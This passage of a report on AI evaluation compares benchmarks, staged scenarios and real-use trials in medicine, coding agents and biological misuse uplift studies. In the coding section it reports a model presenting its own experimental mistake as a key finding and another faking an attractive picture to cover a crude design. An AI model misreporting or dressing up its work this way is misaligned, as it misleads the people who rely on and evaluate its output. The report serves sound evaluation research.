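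Biometric testers dealt with this by testing attacks separately, using forged fingerprints and fake faces. These security tests are the closest biometric equivalent to red teaming. The rate of successful attacks depends on the attackers' skill and persistence as well as on the system, and anyone who learns of a successful attack can repeat it. Averaging that rate with the error rate for ordinary users would give a figure that isn't accurate for either group.

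CoRIx puts the scores from the three levels on the same scale and takes the highest rather than averaging them, which produces some odd results. In the published scores, the television application looks riskier with ordinary users than with people trying to break it. Both on the five shared questions and on guardrail violations alone, scores for all three applications were higher in red teaming than in field testing, as one would expect. The published scores hid this pattern because they included users' lukewarm reviews.

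Leaving attackers out would be a mistake for frontier AI, because misuse is one of the main risks that developers test for. It seems better to record, for every safety test, how realistic the setting was and whether the users were trying to cause a failure.

### Proposals since the pilot

NIST has continued to develop the method. In August 2026 it released a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a four-stage method that organisations can use to design tests around their own goals. The following month it published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations, with Przybocki among its authors.

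Other work at NIST addresses the choice of tasks. The value of a scenario evaluation depends on how closely its tasks match the real application, and an AI's performance on a barbecue menu is a poor guide to its performance in a bank. For *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (Choong, Greene and colleagues, 2026), researchers from NIST and Carnegie Mellon University asked 17 experts from the US financial sector how their organisations use AI. The experts described six uses, including drafting credit memos and reporting suspicious transactions to the authorities. The researchers then used the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to expand these into 107 detailed scenarios and checked its output by hand at each of three stages.

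These scenarios should be more relevant than ARIA's, but they have gaps. All six uses were internal, and none involved a customer talking to a chatbot, perhaps because the experts considered customer-facing uses riskier or did not want to discuss them. The researchers have not yet formally tested their checklist for deciding when a scenario is ready to use. They note that banks rarely learn whether a suspicious activity report helped the police, so even a realistic scenario may lack an outcome to measure.

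Reva Schwartz, listed as the programme's lead in NIST's *ARIA Program Overview*, has since worked on two proposals outside NIST. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes one of them, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME). Thousands of people would work through realistic tasks remotely while scripted chats covered the same tasks, and evaluators would score both with the same criteria. That would remove the main obstacle to comparing ARIA's levels, and testing with thousands of participants could also reveal rarer failures.

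FRAME would also record when people ignore the AI, give up or go back to their old way of working. These cases are somewhat like the passengers whom the airport cameras never photographed, because evaluators who score only completed conversations would miss them. But FRAME's participants would still be working on staged tasks, often proxies for real ones, so FRAME would be a larger and better scenario evaluation, not a test of AI in actual use.

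The other proposal, *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027), goes further, with six stages that start by asking the people affected what worries them and end with monitoring after deployment. Its example is a school whose staff fear that teachers will rely too heavily on a chatbot. Evaluators would turn this worry into something they can observe, such as how often a teacher checks an AI-written quiz before using it. They would measure this in trials, then track the chatbot's use and students' results in real classrooms.

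The last stage would be an operational evaluation, which ARIA never attempted. It would be slow and expensive, and Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that many teams could not sustain it alone. The school is an illustration, and no trial has been run there yet. Even with good monitoring, a change in students' results could have many causes besides the chatbot. The proposal allows for comparison groups, which would help isolate the chatbot's effect, as the areas that waited for fingerprint scanners did for the scanners' effect in Jharkhand.

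## Medical advice from chatbots, from exam questions to clinics

NIST's ARIA pilot had no results from real use to compare with its staged tests. Medicine has such results, including some for OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024. The same model has also answered medical exam questions, advised volunteers acting out an illness, and checked clinicians' work during real consultations in Nairobi.

### Exam questions and harder benchmarks

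MedQA, a popular benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Several frontier models now exceed the pass mark, and *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) calls leaderboards of this kind saturated. Leading models also score higher than most physicians on structured clinical evaluations, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Stanford Medicine (2026) cites a review of more than 500 medical AI studies, in which nearly half used exam-style questions and only 5% used real patient data.

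Some newer benchmarks are much harder. NOHARM, which *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) summarises, has 1,100 tasks taken from cases that primary-care doctors referred to specialists for advice. Its developers tested 20 language models and four medical search tools, which gave recommendations that could cause severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A multiple-choice exam can hardly reveal an omission, because it lists the right answer among the options.

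However, open-ended answers need a judge, and the choice of judge affects the result. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* reports that AI judges were more lenient than the stricter of its clinicians. The AI judges also tended to rate models from their own company higher, enough to change which model looked most cautious.

### Volunteers with a written illness

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) tested whether people could use this medical knowledge. Three doctors wrote ten cases, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

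The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a web search or their own knowledge. Participants read a case as though it had happened to them, then chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Each group completed 600 cases.

When the researchers gave the full cases directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%.

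The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, so if a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did. The choice of what to do next matters more for safety, and the groups did not differ significantly on it. The study therefore shows that the chatbots failed to help people decide what to do, but not that they made those decisions worse.

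The volunteers were not ill, frightened or in pain, which makes this a scenario evaluation. The researchers replaced 98 participants because a chatbot did not respond in time. That was reasonable in a study of conversations, but it excludes failures that would leave real patients without help.

### Two places where the answer got lost

In the transcripts, GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%, for an average of about 69%. Roughly 26 percentage points of the fall from 95% therefore occurred because the chatbots didn't mention a relevant condition. Another 34 points or so were lost because about half the people whose chatbot had mentioned one left it out of their answer.

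Part of the first loss occurred because users left out necessary information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of what was needed. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. An incomplete first message resembles a failure to acquire in biometrics, except that a chatbot can ask for the missing information, as a doctor would.

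The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One reply correctly recommended emergency care, and the other told the user to lie down in a dark room. Two conversations started with correct suggestions, but the model added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail.

The second loss is harder to attribute to either the chatbots or the users. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of the suggestions were correct. Users had little to help them tell the right suggestions from the wrong ones, and their final lists were barely more accurate, at 38.7% correct. At least as much went wrong after the model had produced a right answer as before, whereas most failures at the airports happened before the matcher ran.

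### Could a cheaper test have predicted this?

Bean and colleagues picked 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their cases and compared each model's score with the scores of people using it. The two were largely uncorrelated. In several instances, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) attributes the gap to an unstated assumption that users supply all the facts in one clean prompt and then follow the advice.

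A more promising substitute is a simulated user, a second language model that plays the patient. Bean and colleagues gave simulated users the ten cases and ran 300 conversations.

| | Model alone | Simulated users | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | 57.3% | under 44.2% |

The simulation reproduced a little over half of the fall in naming conditions and none of the fall in choosing a course of action. It was also poor at identifying the difficult cases. When simulated users scored ten points higher on one case than another, people on average scored only two to three points higher on the course of action and about the same on conditions, although these estimates are imprecise because there were only ten cases per model. Simulated users were also too consistent, choosing the right action either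 every time or never in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case.

Simulation can still give an early warning. In January 2025, Harvard Medical School reported a study, also using simulated patients, in which models that did well on standardised medical tests did worse in more realistic conversations. Developers can repeat such tests cheaply after every change to a model. *MedPI* (2026) scored nine models on 105 dimensions, using AI for both the patients and the judges. This makes testing faster, but errors in the simulated patients could combine with lenient judging, so the results need checking against real people.

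All three models in the Oxford-led study are more than two years old. Newer ones may ask better questions and give clearer advice, which would reduce both losses. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on benchmarks but were unsure whether people using them would do better. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, which reviews the study and related research, advises patients not to use public chatbots for diagnosis or triage for now. Researchers will need to update the evidence for that advice with each generation of models.

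### A second opinion at Penda Health

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a year's internship. Penda's AI Consult tool sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o at several points in a visit and returns a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge but can then ignore.

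*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly chosen half its clinicians to receive the tool. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used it. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

The table separates the first month, when clinicians were getting used to the tool, from the seven-week main period. The last two columns are calculated from the reported reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error.

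| Type of error | Reduction, first month | Reduction, main period | Visits with an error, no tool | Visits with an error, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% | 28% | 19% |
| Tests ordered | 14% | 10% | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% | 57% | 49% |

A 13% reduction in treatment errors means one fewer error for every 14 visits, which is a large gain for a busy clinic. But the physicians still found a treatment error in about half the visits where clinicians had the tool.

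These ratings are weak ground truth. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether there was an error only somewhat more often than chance. The physicians also judged the notes without seeing the patient, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may be better record-keeping. Ratings by AI models showed a larger benefit than the physicians' ratings, with a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors when GPT-4.1 was the judge. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be because a language model had already helped to shape the notes.

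Patients' reports showed no clear difference between the groups. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. Penda reached fewer than 40% of patients for this follow-up. Patients' behaviour was also a questionable measure of good care, because those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%).

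### Getting clinicians to use the advice

Penda's first version of the tool, introduced in February 2024, ran only when the clinician clicked a button. An audit of 100 cases found no unsafe advice, but clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often disregarded correct suggestions. The later version ran automatically.

When many clinicians used the tool at once in live use, replies slowed so much that the advice arrived too late. This problem had not shown up in testing. Penda's staff discovered it by watching clinicians at work, and rewrote the software to answer in under three seconds on average.

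Even so, clinicians ignored many warnings in the first month. Penda also ran the tool silently for the comparison group, recording the warnings those clinicians would have seen. At the start, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red warning. Penda appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to promote the tool, coached clinicians individually and showed them how they compared with their peers. The share of visits with unresolved red warnings fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the comparison group.

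The reduction in treatment errors rose from 4% to 13% over the same period, while the underlying model remained GPT-4o. The coaching probably helped, but its effect is hard to isolate because Penda was also fixing the software and adjusting its instructions to the model. The margins of error for the two periods overlap, and the reduction in testing errors shrank slightly.

An infant's death during the first month shows that a correct answer may achieve little. The infant arrived with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, and AI Consult produced several red warnings recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. This response would have counted as a success on a benchmark, but red warnings were not yet reliably visible, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

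### A trial that followed patients for two weeks

A second study at Penda measured whether patients recovered. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, summer 2026) reports a randomised trial with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and OpenAI had no role in its design or analysis.

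The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the margin of error included no effect. The adjustment matters because some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other.

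The best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily miss a benefit of this size. Penda handles about 400,000 visits a year, so the tool would prevent 2,000 failures a year if the estimate applied to all of them. A trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions.

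Physicians again preferred the notes written with AI Consult. The odds that they rated a diagnosis or treatment plan as more appropriate were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. But on more specific checks, clinicians with the tool were no better at prescribing antibiotics for fever, diagnosing high blood pressure or recognising malnutrition in children. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, but they add to the suspicion that the ratings partly reflect the quality of the notes.

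The trial may also have understated what the tool can do. It added no incentives to use AI Consult, although coaching had seemed important in the first study. It also began four days after the earlier rollout ended. If clinicians were randomly assigned without regard to their earlier groups, many in the control group had already used the tool for weeks. Korom and colleagues had found that users learned to avoid mistakes before any warning appeared.

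A two-week trial can also miss the benefit of rare but important diagnoses. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed a clinical officer who heard an unusual sound in an infant's heart and credited AI Consult with prompting a referral. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. Without the referral, the child might have seemed well for the next 14 days.

### The 300,000 "real" interactions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* (Bhimani, Miller and colleagues, 2025). The study evaluated a telephone agent from the company Hippocratic AI that gives patients information, follows up after treatment and handles administrative tasks, but does not diagnose. Over four versions of the agent, the share of correct medical advice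 rose from about 80% to 99.38%.

Hippocratic AI describes the calls in conflicting ways. A summary in its *Clinical Research* calls them real patient calls. But in its *Polaris 3.0 Safety Constellation Architecture*, the chief executive says the company hired 6,234 clinicians to make 307,038 test calls, and counts these separately from 1.85 million calls with patients. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) also says the study took place before deployment, so the calls were almost certainly a very large scenario evaluation.

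The difference matters because nurses and doctors know which symptoms to mention, but half the conversations Bean and colleagues examined began with incomplete information. The company's account of its patient calls suggests other difficulties. Version 2.0 gave correct advice 98.75% of the time in the test calls, but its component for following the main speaker in a noisy place had an error rate of 15%. The company says it used experience from patient calls to reduce that error rate to 2.4% in the next version.

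*Conversational Medical AI* (2024), a smaller study, examined a chatbot called Mo in a live service. General practitioners reviewed each of Mo's messages to patients within 15 minutes. They rated 95% of 298 completed conversations good or excellent and judged none dangerous overall. With that many conversations, the true rate of dangerous ones could still be about 1%. The doctors rated what Mo wrote, so their ratings do not show whether patients understood the advice or followed it. The Oxford-led study found much of its loss in those two steps.

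### GPT-4o with the public and with clinicians

GPT-4o did not measurably help members of the public decide what to do, yet clinicians who used it at Penda made fewer errors, as rated by the physicians. The tasks and measures differed, but the design of AI Consult probably explains some of the difference in results. The model read notes by a trained person who had examined the patient, so it depended less on a layperson to know what was relevant. It then gave the clinician a specific warning when a decision was being made, whereas the public had received a list of possibilities.

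Each kind of test was needed to reach these findings. Without the models' 95% score on the full cases, Bean and colleagues could not have known whether the chatbots lacked the knowledge or failed to convey it. Their staged cases had agreed answers, so they could count the correct suggestions that people left out. The patients at Penda had no agreed answers to check against, but only live use revealed the slow replies and the effort it took to get clinicians to pay attention.

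Clinicians can also make the whole system safer than the model alone. In the trial, physicians reviewed 1,000 outputs that had triggered red warnings and judged 4.2% of them unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, but reviewers linked no serious harm to the tool. Officers could reject bad advice, but they also did not fully follow a lot of good advice. They followed only 19.5% of the outputs in full, and the physicians considered their decisions about whether to follow the advice justified in 28.4% of cases.

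A benchmark would have been a poor guide to which model Penda should use. OpenAI reports that scores on HealthBench, its own test of health conversations, doubled between GPT-4o and its later model o3. But Penda considered speed more important than the extra ability of slower reasoning models, because it is awkward for an officer to withdraw a treatment after explaining it to the patient.

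## Coding agents, from passing tests to accepted work

A computer can run a program and check what it does, so a coding benchmark doesn't need a panel of experts to mark the answers. Coding scores are also more relevant to safety decisions than medical exam scores. A coding agent is a language model that can read files, run commands and edit code by itself, and those skills would also help it act unsupervised or do AI research. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do unaided, writes that developers have identified automating AI research as a key capability to monitor, because it could compress many years of progress into months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the company's benchmark results inform its decisions under the Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities.

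Coding is only part of research, however. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists more than sixty tasks in the research work of a frontier AI company. METR (2026) uses a standard economic formula to estimate uplift, here the factor by which AI raises a researcher's output:

uplift = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

β is the share of time the researcher spent on coding before AI, g is how many times faster AI makes the coding, and σ measures how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. Suppose coding took half the researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster. If σ is close to zero, so that code can't replace anything else, output rises 1.8 times. If σ is 2, it rises 5.5 times. METR doesn't know the right value for AI research and tries a range, so even a perfect measure of coding speed would leave the effect on research very uncertain.

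### How SWE-bench Verified marks a patch

SWE-bench Verified, for years the best-known coding benchmark, contains 500 issues (reported bugs and requests) from 12 open-source projects. The agent receives an issue and the project's code from before anyone fixed the issue, and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. The grader counts the patch as a success if it passes all the tests that the human programmer wrote for the original fix.

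Scoring coding agents by whether their code passes tests is a technology evaluation. Its ground truth is narrow, because the tests cover only the behaviour the programmer thought to check. They don't measure whether anyone else can read or maintain the code.

By August 2025, frontier models were passing 70–75% of the tasks, according to METR's *Research Update* (2025). OpenAI later concluded that the benchmark no longer gave a meaningful signal because of design faults and contamination, meaning that models had been trained on the tasks or their solutions. It recommended a harder replacement, SWE-Bench Pro. Scores on that benchmark's 731 public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation.

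If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solves only the sound ones scores at most 70%, so at least ten points of the 80.3% came from broken tasks. Weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, explain only some of those points. OpenAI's human reviewers judged 34.1% of tasks broken, but weak tests were the fault they named most often in only 9.4% of all tasks. By their count, at least five points came from tasks with other faults, such as tests that demand details missing from the instructions. A model might pass one of those tasks by copying the conventions of nearby code, by luck, or because it had seen the solution.

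### Would the project accept the patch?

In its 2025 update, METR compared automatic marking with a full review. It gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 issues from two large open-source projects, which had taken the projects' own programmers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent passed the programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR then read 15 of the agent's patches in full and judged that none was ready to merge into the project.

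Four of the 15 patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, three broke formatting rules, and two had other quality problems. One had passed even though its main function was wrong. METR estimated that fixing these four patches would take an average of 26 minutes each, about a third of the time a person took to do the whole task.

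Four patches is a small sample. If a project would accept half of all patches that pass the tests, a sample of four would still contain no acceptable ones about 6% of the time. In addition, METR's staff judged the patches, rather than the maintainers who decide what goes into a project.

METR (2026) addressed both problems in a study published in March. Four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch. It mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of those.

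The models' test scores averaged 34.9 percentage points higher than the share of tasks on which the maintainers accepted their patches. METR adjusted for the human baseline by dividing acceptance rates by 68%, the rate at which maintainers accepted human patches that had already been merged. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would therefore score 50%. This adjustment reduced the gap to 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7, so nearly a third of the raw gap came from holding the models to a standard that merged human work often fails too. The adjusted gap may still be too large, because maintainers who recognised an old patch from their own project would have been more likely to accept it, which would raise the human baseline.

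Both scores are for the same patches, written by the same models from the same instructions. Unlike the gap at the airports, the gap between these scores came from using a different judge.

The maintainers rejected some patches for style, but others because the patches broke other code or didn't solve the problem. METR also tried a looser standard, which counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the models' scores were again roughly half their test scores.

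The gap might have been wider under a project's normal rules, because METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, the one fault that all four test-passing patches had in 2025. But each model had a single attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments, so METR doesn't regard the gap as a limit on what the models can do.

### Developers with and without AI

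An unacceptable patch can save time if it is quick to repair, or waste time because the developer has to write instructions, wait for the agent and find its mistakes. METR measured the net effect in a randomised trial between February and June 2025. Experienced developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The best models at the time could complete 40–52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified.

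This was an operational evaluation with random assignment, like the ration study in Jharkhand. Its result applies to the tools available in early 2025. Since then, developers have widely adopted agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which carry out whole tasks.

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part before finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and the 47 newcomers finished them 4% faster, though both margins of error extended to a 9% slowdown. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others declined to take part. One participant completed none of the tasks for which AI was not allowed. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and people who ran several agents at once found it hard to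 say how long each task took.

The missing cases here probably make AI look worse than it is, whereas those in the airport system's test made that system look better. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, is consistent with this. It estimates a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that the developers had predicted would go substantially faster with AI, but it can't include the tasks that nobody submitted.

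Other, less reliable methods suggest much larger gains. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents typically thought AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, possibly because they knew how badly people had judged this before. METR (2026) also analysed 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff from January 2026. An AI judge's estimates implied that the tasks would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without AI. METR calls this a soft upper bound on the true uplift, presumably in part because people give agents jobs they would otherwise have skipped.

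Evidence from merged code also suggests that the 2025 finding of a slowdown is out of date. Epoch AI examined 7,524 changes that OpenAI's public Codex project merged between April 2025 and June 2026. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced work that would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. AI models made these time estimates too, so the exact hours are doubtful, but the project accepted all of the work.

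### Real work in late 2026

Newer tests are designed to measure acceptance directly. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes how Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. Even so, Epoch would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision.

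One of the failures is relevant to automated research. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. Checking that the code ran would probably not have caught this, because the mistake was in the experiment's design and interpretation.

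The result was the same for newer models. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard, including these two, which lead Epoch's index of general capability. But Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping solved tasks keeps a test hard enough to separate models, but it also makes a result of "none" less informative about Epoch's work as a whole.

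Many of the requirements that agents miss are unstated. A company's programmers know its billing rules and coding conventions, and rarely repeat them in each request. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tests agents on private code licensed from companies, where the agents have to work out such rules and conventions. The best agent, using Fable 5.1, succeeded in 38.8% of attempts. The benchmark has only ten tasks, so a different selection could change that figure a lot. Cognition's FrontierCode assesses whether maintainers would merge a patch. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had the top score on that benchmark's hardest tasks, 13.4%.

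The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 freelance projects that extend beyond code to work such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's. The Decoder reports that they rated the best agent's work at least as good as the professional's in 2.5% of projects at launch and 16.1% eight months later. Automating the judging would be risky. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a bathroom design project in which GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model, then used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of it.

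### Ranking models and predicting acceptance

Benchmarks can still be useful for comparing models, and METR says explicitly that it isn't claiming otherwise. NIST's face recognition tests are likewise most dependable for ranking algorithms. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the two leaders on Epoch's work tasks were also close to the top of Epoch's capabilities index, with GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Fable 5.1 at 164.

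But the order depends on the kind of work. Lee puts Fable 5.1 ahead on software benchmarks alone, by 167 to 164. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) likewise places GPT-6.2 Astra first across 11 fields but calls it bad at software engineering.

Rankings are also less useful when scores are close. In METR's maintainer study, GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of 95 tasks, Claude Opus 4 on 60 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63. These scores are nearly the same, but GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality.

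The gap between passing tests and acceptance may also shrink. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mainly in code quality, and METR expects better instructions to fix many of the remaining faults. Acceptance in that study rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year. But among models that were the best available at their release, the difference was only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a difference. Subtracting 24 points from a 2026 model's score is therefore not a sound way to predict how much of its work a project will accept.

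### What a safety threshold would measure

Suppose a developer promises stronger safeguards once a model passes 80% of a coding benchmark. That threshold is meaningful only for that benchmark, just as Essex Police couldn't apply a threshold from NEC's software to Corsight's. It could also go out of date quickly, since scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose by about seven points a month.

The right measure depends on the risk. If the risk is that AI will speed up AI research, accepted work and time saved are more relevant, because a laboratory gains little from experiments it has to redo. But an agent that breaks into a computer only needs code that works, even if a maintainer would reject it for missing documentation. For that risk, passing tests may be the better measure. It could even understate the risk, because METR's models had one attempt at each task and a real agent can keep trying.

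Errors in the two directions also have different consequences. An inflated score triggers safeguards too early, which is expensive, while overly strict tests or a poorly equipped agent could keep a dangerous model's score below the threshold for safeguards. Keeping test questions private may help, but probably not in every case. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of the AI market in which private questions narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few.

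METR's *Progress Report* (2025) includes the relation between benchmark scores and real-world capabilities in its research on loss of control. That relation is still too uncertain to support a precise limit. It would be safer to use a benchmark as an early trigger for slower tests on real work, with the trigger set well below the level that worries the developer. A score below the trigger would still not prove that a model is harmless, especially if the agent had fewer tools or less time in the test than it would have in use.

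## Biological misuse, where real use cannot be the test

Software tools and airport cameras can be tested in real use, because a project can reject a bad patch and an airport can count the passengers its cameras miss. An operational evaluation of biological misuse would be unacceptable, because it would mean letting people who want to start an epidemic try it with an AI model, and they might succeed. Researchers therefore rely on written benchmarks and staged trials. Most of the trials measure uplift by comparing people who have AI with people who have only the internet.

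### Benchmarks that models have overtaken

Most biological benchmarks are sets of written questions. Some test factual knowledge, while others test whether the model can interpret data, plan an experiment or work out why one failed. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, covers troubleshooting and compares models with virologists who answer questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of those experts in early 2025, according to METR (2026). Anthropic reports that Claude went from below the expert baseline to comfortably above it within a year.

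When models did worse than experts, companies could use the scores to help rule out serious risk. Models now do better than experts on most of these tests, so companies can no longer use the scores this way. But a high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous, because the test ends with a written answer that nobody has to carry out.

The benchmarks are also becoming too easy. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks no longer give any information about what new models can do. Recent gains are concentrated in the hardest tasks, which are in theory the most relevant to real-world risk.

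### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In the summer of 2025 the nonprofit Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and all had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks they had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that model the skills needed to reconstruct a virus. They received safety training but no instruction in the tasks. In one group, 76 participants could use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

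The models included o3, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and, for about the last two weeks, GPT-5. They ran without the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests, so the trial measured what the models could contribute, not what the public products would have allowed.

The main outcome was completing three core tasks. Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) did so. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

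That interval is too wide to show that AI made no difference. If the true success rate with only the internet is 6.6%, the rate with AI could be anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%. At the upper end, roughly one more novice in nine would succeed with AI than without it.

The trial was imprecise because so few people finished. Active Site had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Given the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success from AI, which would have raised the rate to about 12%.

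Other results from the trial suggest some benefit. On one core task, keeping cells alive and growing, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They turned to this analysis because so few people had completed the tasks, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

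The AI group also did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls the overall pattern a positive trend. But the steps are not independent evidence, since anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones.

### Better results at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a second study, gave 57 novices biology problems that they could solve entirely on a computer. The questions came from eight benchmarks, and participants worked with or without AI. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, an increase of about three and a half times. The headline figure of 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is a ratio of odds rather than of accuracy.

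Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert results. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for experts and 5.1% for novices without AI. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the study was designed to give novices ample time, so the comparison may favor the novices.

AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, for which all participants had received the key scientific paper. Perhaps much of its value on other tasks came from finding the right information.

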